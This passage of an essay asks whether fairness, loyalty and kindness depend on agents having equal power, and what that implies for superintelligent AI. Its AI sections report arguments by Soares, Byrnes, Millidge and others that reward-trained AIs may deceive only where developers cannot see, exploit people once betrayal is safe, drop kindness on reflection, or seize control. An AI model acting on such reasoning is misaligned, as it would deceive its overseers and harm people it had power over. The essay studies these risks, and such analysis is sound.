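Rivalry among equals also helps explain some less attractive feelings. The principle that Avataneo and colleagues call authority is a wish to be ahead of others, and it is stable in some games. They cite a survey in which half the respondents would have given up half their real income to earn more than other people. This wish makes some sense among rivals, because if my neighbour doubles his wealth and mine stays the same, I may be less able to resist him or compete with him for a partner. Envy can therefore help keep power equal, but it is also directed at people who have harmed nobody, such as the !Kung hunter with his unusually large catch.

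Revenge makes sense where nobody is strong enough to act as a judge. People who always strike back are risky targets, even if striking back hurts them more than the original injury did. In earlier surveys that Curry and colleagues review, 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge. Vengeance by a kin group was legitimate in 90 of 168 societies, and in 38 of them it was a moral duty. When families take collective responsibility for their members, avengers may kill a man for something his cousin did.

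Loyalty has a similar drawback. People who need allies against rival groups have reason to favour their own side, and less reason to restrain themselves with strangers who cannot punish them. Curry and colleagues cite another survey in which 77 of 83 cultures had moderate to very high loyalty to the local community. They count going to war for one's group as a form of helping it, and their definition of respect for property includes not stealing "from your group at least".

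People also interpret fairness to suit themselves, so rivals who are both committed to it can still use it against each other. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, in another comment on the same paper, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to split them equally.

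### Kindness that does not need equal power

Parental care is the clearest case of kindness that doesn't depend on equality, since a baby can neither return a favour nor punish neglect. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how natural selection can favour help to relatives. A gene for helping can spread if

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *r* is how closely they are related. For a parent and child *r* is 1/2, so help that costs the parent 1 must benefit the child by more than 2. For first cousins *r* is 1/8, so the benefit must be more than 8. The formula doesn't include the relative's power.

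Kin selection explains who gets help better than it explains why the helper feels tenderness. Burying beetles, for example, can spread their genes by killing some of their larvae and feeding them to the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who calculate relatedness exactly and care about each relative in proportion. They suggest that humans evolved something cruder because our ancestors weren't clever enough for such calculations. In their account, love for family, friends and sexual partners blurred into a general goodwill that could reach people outside the family. If so, some kindness to strangers may have begun as care for children rather than as a bargain between rivals.

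The philosopher Brian Skyrms offers another explanation, in which cooperators do well because they mostly meet other cooperators. Suppose a fraction *r* of each farmer's meetings are with someone who follows the same strategy, and the rest are random. When cooperators are rare, they get about 3*r* on average and cheats get about 1, so cooperators do better if *r* is above one-third. If *r* is above one-half, they do better no matter how common they are.

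Cooperation can spread when cooperators live near each other, even if nobody remembers past meetings or punishes anyone. Neighbours may resemble each other because children settle near their parents, or because people copy whatever works for the family next door. But neighbours also compete for the same land and food, and in some models this competition cancels out the advantage of living among cooperators. Skyrms's mechanism also favours kindness to people who behave similarly, which leaves out many of those who most need help.

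Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that empathy may be partly a by-product of early humans' need to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other people's brains were too complicated to model from scratch, so evolution reused the observer's own brain to simulate being the other person. Because the brain doesn't fully separate this simulation from its own feelings, we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe.

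Rivalry still matters in this account because it made prediction useful. But the wince comes from how the brain makes the prediction, and it doesn't require the injured person to be powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares present the account as a guess. Some evidence fits the idea that concern for others has an early, inherited basis. Avataneo and colleagues cite findings that 34-hour-old babies cry when they hear crying, and that identical twins are more alike in their moral views than fraternal twins. Neither finding shows that empathy arose as a by-product, and newborns may cry without any concern for the other baby.

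Religion and moral argument can extend sympathy further than any of these processes. Yudkowsky and Soares give Christian belief much of the credit for the end of slavery, and add that we don't yet know whether a society can remain universalist for a century or two after such belief fades. But slave owners quoted the Bible too, and in Haiti enslaved people ended slavery by defeating their masters in a revolution that began in 1791, which fits the rivalry account better than the religious one.

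Moral argument may itself depend on a rough balance of power. Gintis argues that persuasion became valuable because leaders could no longer rule by force. A king with a loyal army has less need to persuade people. But once an idea such as universal equality has spread, it can lead people to help others who have no power over them, as many British campaigners against the slave trade did.

### How much of morality depends on equality?

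Curry and colleagues provide a rough way to compare these accounts. In their theory of morality as cooperation, moral values are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

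They tested this with ethnographic records from 60 societies, chosen to represent all the major regions of the world. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources, and coders checked whether each paragraph described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. Of the 962 observations this produced, 961 described the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where one source reported that people admired open theft because it showed dominance. Seven other passages from Chuuk approved of respecting property.

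The table shows how many societies each value appeared in. Curry and colleagues do not classify the values by power, so the last column is an interpretation based on the cooperation problem they associate with each value.

| Value | Societies out of 60 | Role of equal power |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | Helpful, since a much stronger person could simply take the thing |
| Helping kin | 47 | None |
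| Helping one's group | 44 | Members must need each other but can differ in strength |
| Returning favours | 43 | Each side must be able to withhold something |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | None, since the value presupposes inequality |
| Being brave | 32 | Little, since displays of strength help to settle who gives way |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 | Strong, since equal bargaining power leads to equal shares |

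Fairness, the value that depends most clearly on equality, appeared in only nine societies, partly because the coding was strict. The researchers excluded general praise for sharing because they often couldn't tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or strangers. The coders also agreed poorly on this category before they discussed their disagreements. Societies with more written material tended to show more of the seven values, so a value may be missing only because nobody wrote about it.

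Curry and colleagues also suggest that fairness and the return of favours were relatively rare partly because people dealt more often with relatives, group members and high-status individuals than with mobile strangers of equal status. If they are right, relations between independent equals were only one part of the social life that shaped morality, and perhaps not the largest.

The score of 961 out of 962 also needs some caution. The coders counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" as approval, and two of the three had co-written the paper, although the third did not know the hypothesis. The study recorded only whether a value was present, not how strongly people held it or whom it covered. It supports the claim that these values are widespread, but it cannot show which evolutionary process produced them.

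Some of morality may lie outside the seven values. The psychologist Paul Bloom objects in his comment that people everywhere care about sexual behaviour and the treatment of the dead, and that hitting someone without cause may be a more basic wrong than any failure to cooperate. Curry and colleagues reply that people judge harm by its role in cooperation, condemning unprovoked attacks but accepting punishment and self-defence. This explains reasonably well when people excuse violence, but less well why someone would be distressed by the suffering of an animal that can never cooperate with them.

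Step 2 of the argument about superintelligence treats fairness, loyalty and kindness as values that all depend on agents having similar power. The evidence supports this best for fairness and for the guilt and resentment that discourage cheating in exchanges. Loyalty depends more on needing allies than on being equal to them. Kindness has the weakest link to equal power, because parental care and empathy can both produce it towards someone helpless.

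## How a useful strategy becomes something valued for itself

Natural selection favoured cooperation because it helped people survive and raise children. A person can get those benefits without caring about anyone, yet people do care about their friends. Evolution may have produced real caring because working out when cooperation is beneficial takes time and effort, or because people trust a sincere partner more than a calculating one. These explanations may not apply to an AI, which could do such calculations easily and could have other ways to earn trust.

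### Rules that save calculation

Suppose a villager walks past his neighbour's unlocked store every day. On one day in fifty, he could take something worth 10 without anyone ever knowing. If he could always tell which days were safe, stealing would bring him an average of 0.2 a day. But if the time and attention he spends checking are worth more than 0.2 a day to him, he does better to follow a flat rule against stealing. Misjudging one day in 500 would also cancel the whole gain if the village fined thieves 100.

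Millidge sees human values as rules of this kind. He calls them a "distilled heuristic" of the game theory behind cooperation and says people follow them because they can't work out every case from scratch. In his account, evolution supplied drives such as affection, curiosity and anger, and people learn most of the rest from their culture. Each generation restates what it learned in more general terms, until people arrive at theories such as utilitarianism.

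This account gives Millidge a reason to doubt that advanced AIs would have values at all. An AI that can work out the best move in every situation doesn't need a rule against stealing. Such AIs might still cooperate, and might build something that looks like a civilization, but each would keep calculating when to betray the others, though Millidge adds that betrayal might never be the best move.

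How easily an AI can work out when cheating is safe depends partly on which other agents it deals with. If it dealt only with people, it could perhaps predict them well enough to know. Predicting equally capable AIs would be much harder, because each would be trying to predict the others and might be hiding its own plans. Even very intelligent agents could therefore still need simple rules if their rivals were about as capable as they were.

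### Shortcuts and intrinsic values

An agent follows a rule to save calculation, but that does not explain why it would keep the rule once the rule had clearly stopped being useful. The commenter on Millidge's talk who remembered giving up the habit of asking for lifts, probably the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that Millidge conflates two distinctions. One is between intrinsic and instrumental values. The other is whether an agent that uses friendship as a means works out the benefits each time or follows a rule it worked out once.

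People drop learned shortcuts easily. Someone who has walked the same way for decades changes their gait as soon as they put on high heels. People of modest intelligence revise these shortcuts all the time, so an AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to abandon cooperation when it stopped being useful. An agent with a cooperative shortcut might just take a little longer to think of betrayal than a calculating one would, and the commenter counts neither as a real friend.

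Evolved friendship is more robust than a calculated alliance because a person who enjoys a friend's company hasn't worked out what the friendship is for, and so has no calculation to revise when the friend stops being useful.

But people also come to value things that evolution did not build in. Adults convert to religions, and some die for their new faith. A woman whose parents punished her for lying may, at forty, refuse to tell a lie that nobody could discover. Learning within one life can therefore produce intrinsic values as well as shortcuts. It may do so only because people are born with other drives, such as a wish for approval, that lead them to adopt the values of those around them. If so, an AI would need something in its design or training that has the same effect.

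Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), doubts that training by reward would turn a useful strategy into something an AI values for its own sake. An AI trained this way looks for any action that achieves its objective. If penalized for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies its developers would catch, and if rewarded for making people happy, it may try drugging them. Evolution made people less ruthless by giving them social instincts, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to give an equivalent to an AI that learns mainly from reward.

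He makes an exception for AIs that learn by imitating people, as he thinks today's language models mostly do, because the people they imitate are not ruthless. One commenter on the essay pointed out that developers now add more and more training by reward to these models, but thought optimists would still expect the models to keep human-like goals because they start from imitation.

### Sincerity as a commitment

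The economist Robert Frank offered a reason why evolution would produce motives that people act on even at a loss. In an example from his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988), a man owns a briefcase worth $200, and going to court over its theft would cost him $300 in lost earnings. A thief who knows that the owner goes to court only when it is worth the money can safely take the briefcase. But if the thief knows that the owner would go to court out of anger, he leaves it alone. The owner's temper protects his property, and he never loses the $300.

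Frank applied the same reasoning to honesty and affection. A shopkeeper who wants to open a second branch needs a manager who won't steal even when nobody could catch him. She can't trust someone who is honest only when it benefits him, however well he has behaved under supervision. So she hires a manager who would feel terrible about stealing, and they both gain. His conscience benefits him because other people can recognize it, even though it makes him pass up every safe opportunity to steal.

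For this to work, sincerity has to be visible and hard to fake. Frank argued that emotions show in the face and voice in ways people can't fully control. In a later experiment by Frank and two colleagues, strangers talked in groups of three for half an hour and then played a one-off prisoner's dilemma with one another. Their predictions of who would cheat were better than chance, though far from perfect.

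Checking for sincerity takes effort, which leaves room for some cheats. Suppose farmers with the same payoffs as before meet each partner only once. A sincere farmer always helps, but he can give up 0.6 to make sure his partner is sincere, which leaves him with 2.4. If he picks a partner at random instead, he gets 3 from a sincere one and nothing from a cheat, so he averages the same 2.4 when one farmer in five is a cheat. When cheats are rarer than that, sincere farmers stop checking and the cheats prosper. When cheats are more common, sincere farmers check, so cheats can pair only with each other and get 1 each. The population therefore tends to settle at about one cheat in five. Frank's own model also predicts a lasting mixture of honest people and cheats.

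Frank's account explains intrinsic values better than the effort of calculation does. If a person's affection vanished whenever betrayal became safe, it would give others no extra reason to trust him. So selection for trustworthiness favours affection that lasts even when the person no longer needs his partners. But this selection happens only among agents who can refuse a partner they distrust, so the shopkeeper's conscience test doesn't protect her from a man who can take her shop.

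Millidge suggests that AIs could inspect one another's internal workings. A sincere AI might then be able to prove its sincerity more directly than a person can. But inspection could also make sincerity unnecessary, because AIs that saw a betrayal coming could prevent it. Millidge expects many human values to disappear under such conditions, since their function is to prevent cheating.

### Would another mind turn cooperation into kindness?

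In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares acknowledges the evidence that people benefit from caring about others. People can often detect partners who don't care about them, those partners do worse, and sociopathy has not taken over the species. He still gives four reasons to expect an AI to turn out differently. Some of the replies to his argument come from supporters of shard theory, a research programme that tries to explain how rewards during one lifetime of learning form a mind's values.

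Soares first argues that other traits can serve the purpose that kindness served for our ancestors. An agent can win allies through a long record of honesty, by making its thoughts easy for others to read, or by merging with them. None of these requires it to care what its allies want. One reader objected that Soares only assumes that kindness helped our ancestors by winning them allies, and that the ability to form alliances may consist partly of kindness. That may well be true of humans, who have never been able to read each other's minds or merge, but it is less convincing for AIs, which might be able to do both.

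He also argues that many details of human kindness could have been different. Minds that adopt some of their partners' goals can differ in how many they adopt, how long they stay patient with a bad partner, which kinds of cheating they notice, and where they draw the line between tolerance and friendship. A very different mind might differ from ours in all of these ways, and people might not recognize the result as kindness. Power might also corrupt an AI in a way that nobody knew to guard against, unlike the familiar ways it corrupts people. A commenter on Millidge's talk similarly imagined tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differ from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's.

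How serious this problem is depends on how much of human kindness an AI would need. Another commenter on the talk noted that affection can be as simple as linking a companion with good things such as food, or as complex as human friendship, with its rituals and limits. Many kinds of mind might develop the simple version. One supporter of shard theory doesn't want to copy everyday human niceness and would settle for an AI that cares about other agents for their own sake, though he regards even this as one of the hard parts of the problem. This might not be enough, because an AI that cared only about people's comfort could keep them comfortable and give them no say in their lives.

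Soares's third reason is that empathy depends on how a brain works. If people feel a stranger's pain because they simulate others with their own brains, an AI built differently may not feel it. Many separate parts of the AI might do what pain does in us, so the sight of an injured person might not trigger anything like pain. More generally, minds built differently can learn different things from the same training.

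Supporters of shard theory reply that the brain's learning machinery matters, not the selection that built it, so engineers could work out how human social instincts operate and build something similar without recreating Stone Age conditions. They agree with Soares that rerunning evolution in the hope of getting kindness would be a hopeless plan. Their reply shows that people might be able to build a kind AI on purpose, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to become kind simply because it developed among rivals.

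### What reflection does to a half-formed value

The remaining argument in *Niceness is unnatural* is about reflection, in which an agent examines its own goals and resolves the conflicts among them. Soares imagines an AI that is kind only when a smiling person stands in front of its camera. When it notices that it is indifferent to everyone it can't see, it could resolve the conflict by extending its kindness to distant people or by dropping the kindness. In another example, the AI is kind to the individuals it deals with but thinks about game theory in the abstract, as some human theorists do, and reaches unkind conclusions. It might then decide that the theory is right and replace its kindness with other ways to secure cooperation.

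How strong a value is now is a poor guide to whether it will survive reflection. Soares describes a person who enjoys mocking his opponents but has a slight doubt about it. After enough reflection he may give up the mockery, even though his pleasure in it was at first much stronger than his doubt. An AI with a slight doubt about being kind could give up its kindness in a similar way.

Supporters of shard theory answer that an agent that already cares about others, and approves of caring, will try to protect that value. A father who loves his daughter would refuse a pill that made him stop loving her, even if it would make his life happier, because he foresees what would happen to her. Bostrom's claim that agents with very different goals would each try to keep their own goals unchanged also supports this reply.

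This argument works best against Soares's example of game theory. Another tool can replace kindness without loss only if kindness was a means to something else. An agent that wants its neighbour to be well would see that the replacement leaves out what it wants. One commenter therefore asked what standard an AI would use to choose between possible sets of final goals, since the standard can't simply be efficiency. The example of the smiling person is harder to answer, because the conflict is within kindness itself and the AI has to decide what it originally cared about.

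The shard theory supporter who replied accepts that a value is at risk until the agent endorses it, and that connecting the value firmly enough to the agent's reflection is probably difficult. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. An AI whose concern for others became broad and stable before it could revise itself would have reason to preserve that concern. Soares's outcome would be more likely if the AI began revising itself while the concern was still narrow.

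### Companies and sociopaths

The blogger nostalgebraist has argued that very intelligent AIs would not be ruthless with one another. Even if each had some simple and inane goal, they would notice that constant undercutting left them all worse off. In *Response to nostalgebraist*, Byrnes agrees that advanced AIs could cooperate well but denies that they would need kindness to do it, giving companies as his example.

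Companies cooperate all the time without caring about each other's profits. They write detailed contracts, inspect each other's audited accounts and ask about each other's past dealings. They may also put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until both sides have done what they promised.

Byrnes concedes that contracts are an imperfect substitute for caring. Two companies with a contract have to call in lawyers whenever something changes, and both could do better if each cared about the other's profits to a carefully chosen degree. In Mohseni's formula, where α measures how much an agent cares about someone else's payoff, both companies might gain by raising α above 0. But agents can remain stuck in an arrangement that is worse for everyone, and Byrnes thinks advanced AIs could get most of the benefit of caring through better contracts or by merging.

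Companies are an imperfect model for such AIs because their human managers bring ordinary honesty and friendship to work, and because a court stronger than either company enforces their contracts. Byrnes notes that he mostly has large American businesses in mind. Where people can't rely on courts and institutions as much, the two sides of a joint venture share drinks and meet each other's families before they form it. Personal trust and legal enforcement can therefore partly replace each other. This fits Frank's account, but it also suggests that agents with very good enforcement would have less use for affection.

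AIs that relied on contracts would need an enforcer. An AI that could overpower the enforcer would have no reason to honour a contract it no longer liked, unless it valued keeping its word. Byrnes's example therefore supports cooperation without kindness only where every party can be punished for breaking a contract.

Byrnes's other example is the high-functioning sociopath, a capable person who feels little guilt or compassion. One of the two sociopaths he has known well became head of research at a major university. Sociopaths are often bad at the tedious work that their long-term plans require. Byrnes suspects that a single feature of the brain causes both their lack of compassion and their dislike of tedium, though he admits that he can't prove it. If he is right, their trouble with tedious work would not show that people need compassion to function well.

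Sociopaths are good evidence for Byrnes's claim that an intelligent mind can work without compassion. They are much weaker evidence about how a society of such minds would behave, because sociopaths live among mostly honest people and can profit from the trust those people place in one another.

Sociopathy has also remained a minority trait, although selection should have made compassion rare by now if it were only a handicap. In Frank's model, cheats do well while they are few and badly once others start watching for them, which would explain why sociopaths persist but are uncommon. But this limit depends on partners who can detect a cheat and refuse to deal with him, so it wouldn't restrain an agent that nobody could refuse.

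### When betrayal becomes safe

Suppose two farmers, Ann and Bob, have helped each other with every harvest for twenty years, and each has gained 3 a year. Ann then becomes so powerful that Bob can no longer punish her. She can now make him help her without helping him in return, which would give her 5 a year and him 0.

If Ann helped only because it benefited her, she stops at once. If she was following a learned shortcut, she keeps helping until she notices that her situation has changed. That could take a few days or several harvests, depending on how much she stands to gain and how often she thinks about it.

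If she cares about Bob, the result depends on how much. Using Mohseni's formula, with Bob's gains in place of the human payoff, helping is worth (1 − α) × 3 + α × 3 to her, which is always 3. Exploiting him is worth (1 − α) × 5. She keeps helping if

3 ≥ 5 × (1 − α)

so α must be at least 0.4. At an α of 0.2 she exploits him despite caring about him. More power makes the test harder, because if exploiting Bob brought her 30 a year, α would have to be at least 0.9.

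Even weak caring could matter a great deal to Bob. With an α of 0.2, Ann would give up 1 to bring him anything more than 4, so she might exploit his labour and also pay for his doctor. A commenter on *Response to nostalgebraist* argues similarly that an AI that took control might spare most people if it were even slightly kind, because keeping them alive would take few of its resources. The commenter still sees a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die.

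Ann might also value keeping her word, which is different from caring about Bob. She would then honour their agreement no matter how much she could gain by breaking it, but might do nothing for him after it ended.

| Ann's motive | The first harvest after betrayal becomes safe | Later harvests | If Bob falls ill and can never help again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Exploits him | Exploits him | Abandons him |
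| Learned shortcut | Probably helps | Exploits him once she notices that she can | Abandons him once she notices that helping no longer pays |
| Keeping her word | Helps | Helps while the agreement lasts | Does whatever they agreed |
| Weak caring (α = 0.2) | Exploits him | Exploits him, but does him cheap favours | Helps if he gains over four times what it costs her |
| Strong caring (α = 0.5) | Helps | Helps, unless reflection changes what she values | Helps if he gains more than it costs her |

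Bob can't tell from twenty years of shared harvests which of these motives Ann has, because all of them lead her to help while he can still retaliate. He could learn more from occasions when she had to give something up to help him and could get nothing in return. But if Ann expected to become powerful one day and suspected that Bob was testing her, she would have good reason to help him on those occasions too, whether or not she cared about him.

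## How people treat those who cannot resist them

Philosophers have long argued about what someone in Ann's position would do. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. Gyges uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon then imagines giving one ring like this to a just man and another to an unjust man, and claims that both would soon behave the same way.

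Glaucon bases this on a theory of where justice comes from. People would most like to do wrong without punishment, and they most fear suffering wrong without being able to retaliate. Since most can't secure the first or avoid the second, they agree not to wrong one another. Anyone strong enough to break the agreement would be mad to keep it. Glaucon presents this as a common opinion that he wants Socrates to refute. Socrates replies that injustice throws a person's soul into disorder, so a tyrant is miserable however much he takes. This reply rests on a view of human psychology and might not apply to a different kind of mind.

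Glaucon also recognizes Bob's difficulty in judging Ann, since a man who acts justly may only want the good reputation that this brings. To solve it, he imagines a just man whom everyone believes to be wicked until he dies.

In Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), people are so nearly equal that the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others. This equality first leads to conflict, because two people who want the same thing both hope to get it, and each has reason to strike first. Since nobody can be sure of winning, they all gain by handing their power to a ruler who can enforce promises. A later chapter, *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, argues that a man with irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone as he pleased. Hobbes thinks God's right to rule comes from such power, which entitles God to make even a blameless man like Job suffer.

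In *Of Justice* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thinks that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would place no limits on us, so they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. A person who owes a horse gentle treatment in this sense shouldn't beat it, but may still sell it or take away its field. According to *Hume on Resentment*, a commentary on this passage, Hume restricts true society to rough equals, whose interests help to shape the rules of justice. Weaker beings can live in such a society without having any say in its rules.

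Hume's examples suggest that compassion does not reliably restrain the powerful. He says that Europeans imagined themselves to be as far above American Indians as people are above animals, and abandoned the restraints of both justice and humanity in dealing with them. He is more hopeful about women. He thinks men acting together are strong enough to deny them property, but that women can usually break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion. If so, women have a kind of power that his imagined creatures lack. That power had limited effect in Hume's Britain, where a wife's movable property generally passed to her husband.

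### Contracts that leave people out

David Gauthier developed this idea into a full moral theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats him as a leading Hobbesian contractarian, a philosopher who derives moral rules from what self-interested people would agree to. Like Frank, he argues that even self-interested people gain by becoming trustworthy.

In Gauthier's theory, people may not improve their bargaining position by making others worse off than they would have been alone. Suppose a man and a woman can produce 10 together, while alone she could produce 6 and he could produce nothing. Gauthier's theory, like the Nash bargaining solution, gives her 8 and him 2. If the man is strong enough to rob her of the 6, a bargain based on what each would get without a deal would reverse these shares, but Gauthier rules this out. Gauthier thinks a self-interested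 man should accept this limit, because his victim would have no reason to keep a bargain based on robbery once she could escape it. This reason wouldn't apply to an agent that could threaten her forever.

Under a morality based on mutual benefit, people who can add nothing to what others produce also have no claim to a share. Gauthier accepts this consequence and places animals and people born with severe disabilities outside such a morality. Others may still love and look after them.

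The philosopher Brian Barry replied in *Theories of Justice* (1989) that justice matters especially when power is extremely unequal. Nussbaum (2004), in *Beyond the social contract*, objects that theories based on mutual advantage among rough equals neglect people with cognitive impairments and animals. She starts instead from the view that people are social and needy animals whose dignity doesn't depend on what they produce. The problem may not be limited to Gauthier's theory. John Rawls, the most influential modern theorist of the social contract, based people's claims to justice on their status as moral persons. But Stark, in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, points out that he also accepted Hume's idea that justice applies only among people of equal ability, which seems to exclude those who depend on others.

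Peter Vanderschraaf has tried to show that mutual advantage can protect the weak. Suppose the people in a village need each other's help with the harvest, but one sick man can never help anyone. The villagers might adopt a rule that anyone who refuses to feed him gets no help from the others. Each villager then has a selfish reason to feed him, although none of them needs him. But a rule of letting him starve could be just as stable. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* accepts that Vanderschraaf has shown that such protection is possible, but concludes that theories of justice based on mutual advantage cannot guarantee it.

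These philosophers mostly disagree about what people owe the weak, not about what the strong will do. Barry and Nussbaum could be right about justice even if every powerful agent ignored it. Still, many people find Gauthier's conclusion repellent, which is some evidence that human values are more than a bargain among equals.

### Care, cooperation and deference

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a distinction similar to Hume's in *Moral strategies at different capability levels* (2022). He describes three ways of being altruistic towards another agent and argues that each suits a different balance of ability.

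| Attitude | What it aims at | Whom it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | The other's welfare, as the carer defines it | Much less capable agents, such as infants and animals | The carer may override what the other wants |
| Cooperation | The other's ability to reach goals of its own | Agents of comparable ability | It may exclude agents outside the group that cooperates |
| Deference | Obedience to the other | Trustworthy agents who are much more capable | The stronger agent may exploit it |

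Care alone works badly among peers. Two adults who each try to do what is best for the other may disagree about what that is, and neither can fully trust the other's motives. Honesty and fairness let them deal with each other without agreeing on what is best. An infant can't make or keep an agreement, so cooperation is a poor basis for treating one. One reader of the essay noted that a family can go through all three stages, as parents care for a small child, cooperate with the grown one and defer to that child when they are old.

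The argument from comparable power applies mainly to cooperation. An AI that outgrew all its rivals would lose its selfish reasons to be fair and honest, but any care it had for weaker beings wouldn't have depended on their strength. It would also have no one more capable to defer to. Ngo suggests that deference is unnatural for an agent far more capable than everyone around it, and that this is one reason it is hard to build a very capable AI that does what people intend.

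Another reader objected to listing future people among those who mainly need care, because we want them to be free as well as happy. Many people fear a future in which humans are content but AIs make all the decisions. Ngo answered that if only fulfilling preferences mattered, someone could create people who wanted only easy things, such as for grass to be green. The reader replied that concern for happiness has the same flaw, because someone could create people whom green grass makes ecstatic. An agent powerful enough to choose what others want can easily meet either standard, so whether it treats them well depends on how it understands welfare and freedom.

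### Tolerance without a balance of power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether tolerance and respect for boundaries are more than a truce among equals. In an essay on being "nicer than Clippy" (an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips), he argues that nice agents give some weight to what others want, even when they don't share those wants and could safely ignore them. This differs from caring about others' welfare, because someone might respect a neighbour's wish to spend all his money on stamps while thinking the neighbour would be happier with a piano.

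Carlsmith imagines a group of people who love making paperclips and are otherwise kind and law-abiding. They are also cleverer and better organized than their neighbours, and through honest trade they become more powerful than all other groups combined. Their neighbours would wonder whether the good behaviour would last. Suppose it does, and everyone else keeps a safe and generous share, but most of the resources of the future go into paperclips. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is a very different kind of problem from one group killing everyone else and taking their property.

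He agrees that tolerance is useful partly because it lets groups with different values and comparable power live together, and that its past usefulness helps explain why people came to value it for itself. He also thinks humans and AIs may have comparable power at some important stages, so the practical benefits of tolerance could still matter. But once one side holds all the power, only its ethics can protect the other side's boundaries.

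Toleration that begins as a truce can outlast the balance of power that produced it. In 1598 the Edict of Nantes ended decades of religious war in France by giving the Protestant minority the right to worship and control of many fortified towns. The crown destroyed the Protestants' military strength in the 1620s but still let them worship. Louis XIV banned Protestant worship in 1685, and about 200,000 Protestants fled. Toleration had lasted more than fifty years after they could no longer defend it, but it had become much more fragile.

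The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, fare better. They hunt with bows and arrows and reject contact with outsiders, and the Indian government forbids anyone to land there. When islanders killed an American missionary in 2018, India did not punish them. They could not stop the Indian state by force, so its restraint seems to come from respect for their wishes and a desire to protect them from disease, though India also has little to gain from the island.

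### Experiments with power

Researchers can test how people treat those who can't resist by comparing two economic games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In the dictator game, the second player has to accept whatever the first decides. Fear of refusal may explain generous offers in the ultimatum game, but not in the dictator game.

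In the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse the offer, players offered 40 per cent of the money on average across 37 papers (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen 2004). In the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse, a meta-analysis of 616 experimental treatments found that players gave about 28 per cent on average (Engel 2011). This suggests that most of the generosity remains when the other player cannot refuse, although the two averages come from different sets of experiments. About 36 per cent of dictators gave nothing, 17 per cent gave half and 5 per cent gave everything.

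Small changes to the game can remove most of this generosity. In an experiment by John List (2007), both players started with $5 and the dictator had another $5 to divide. About 71 per cent of dictators gave something. When they could also take up to $5 from the other player, only about 10 per cent gave anything, and on average dictators took about $2.50. Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002) had dictators earn the money by answering test questions. When even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what, about 95 per cent of these dictators gave nothing. Many dictators in the ordinary game may therefore give because the situation makes giving seem expected.

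Some generosity responds to need. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman (1996) found that dictators gave about 11 per cent of the money to an anonymous student but 31 per cent to the Red Cross. Neither recipient could reward or punish the dictator.

Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) studied the effect of power by making some participants leaders, who decided how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could benefit the whole group, or take more for themselves in a way that cost the group more than they gained. The first study, with 478 participants, varied how many followers and how many options each leader had. Leaders with more of either were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. In a second study, with 240 participants who played over a longer period, people who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect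 of power as the game went on.

These findings fit the saying that power corrupts, but a leader with more options also has more opportunities to take money. The experiment can't easily separate a change in what leaders cared about from a change in what they could get away with.

Psychologists have also claimed that power weakens empathy. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked participants to remember having power over someone, or someone having power over them, and then to draw a letter E on their foreheads. Those who remembered having power were almost three times as likely to draw the E so that it looked correct to themselves but backwards to anyone facing them. This seemed to show that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. But the study had only 57 participants, and when Many Labs 3 (2016), a large replication project, repeated another experiment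 from the same paper with more than 3,000 people, it found no clear effect.

Related claims about wealth have also been challenged. A 2012 paper by Paul Piff and colleagues reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off pedestrians and other drivers, but a later attempt to repeat its traffic studies didn't confirm this. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop delivered envelopes of money, addressed to someone else, to rich and poor households in a Dutch city. The rich returned them more often because they needed the money less. After accounting for this, the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others.

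### Animals, conquest and slavery

Laboratory games last an hour and involve small sums. History is harder to interpret, but the stakes are much higher.

Farm animals come closest to Hume's imagined creatures, although they reason much less than those creatures would. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, mostly chickens, and raise a large share of them in crowded industrial farms. Yet many of the same people dislike cruelty to animals. In 2018 nearly 63 per cent of California's voters supported a law that gave hens, pigs and calves more space. Americans spend around $150 billion a year on their pets. How people treat an animal depends much more on its role in their lives than on its capacity to suffer, since a pig can probably suffer as much as a dog.

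Animals can't withhold what people want from them, so being useful doesn't protect them from harm. But losing their usefulness can also be bad for them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after engines had replaced most of them. Owners' affection kept some horses alive, but far fewer than their work had supported.

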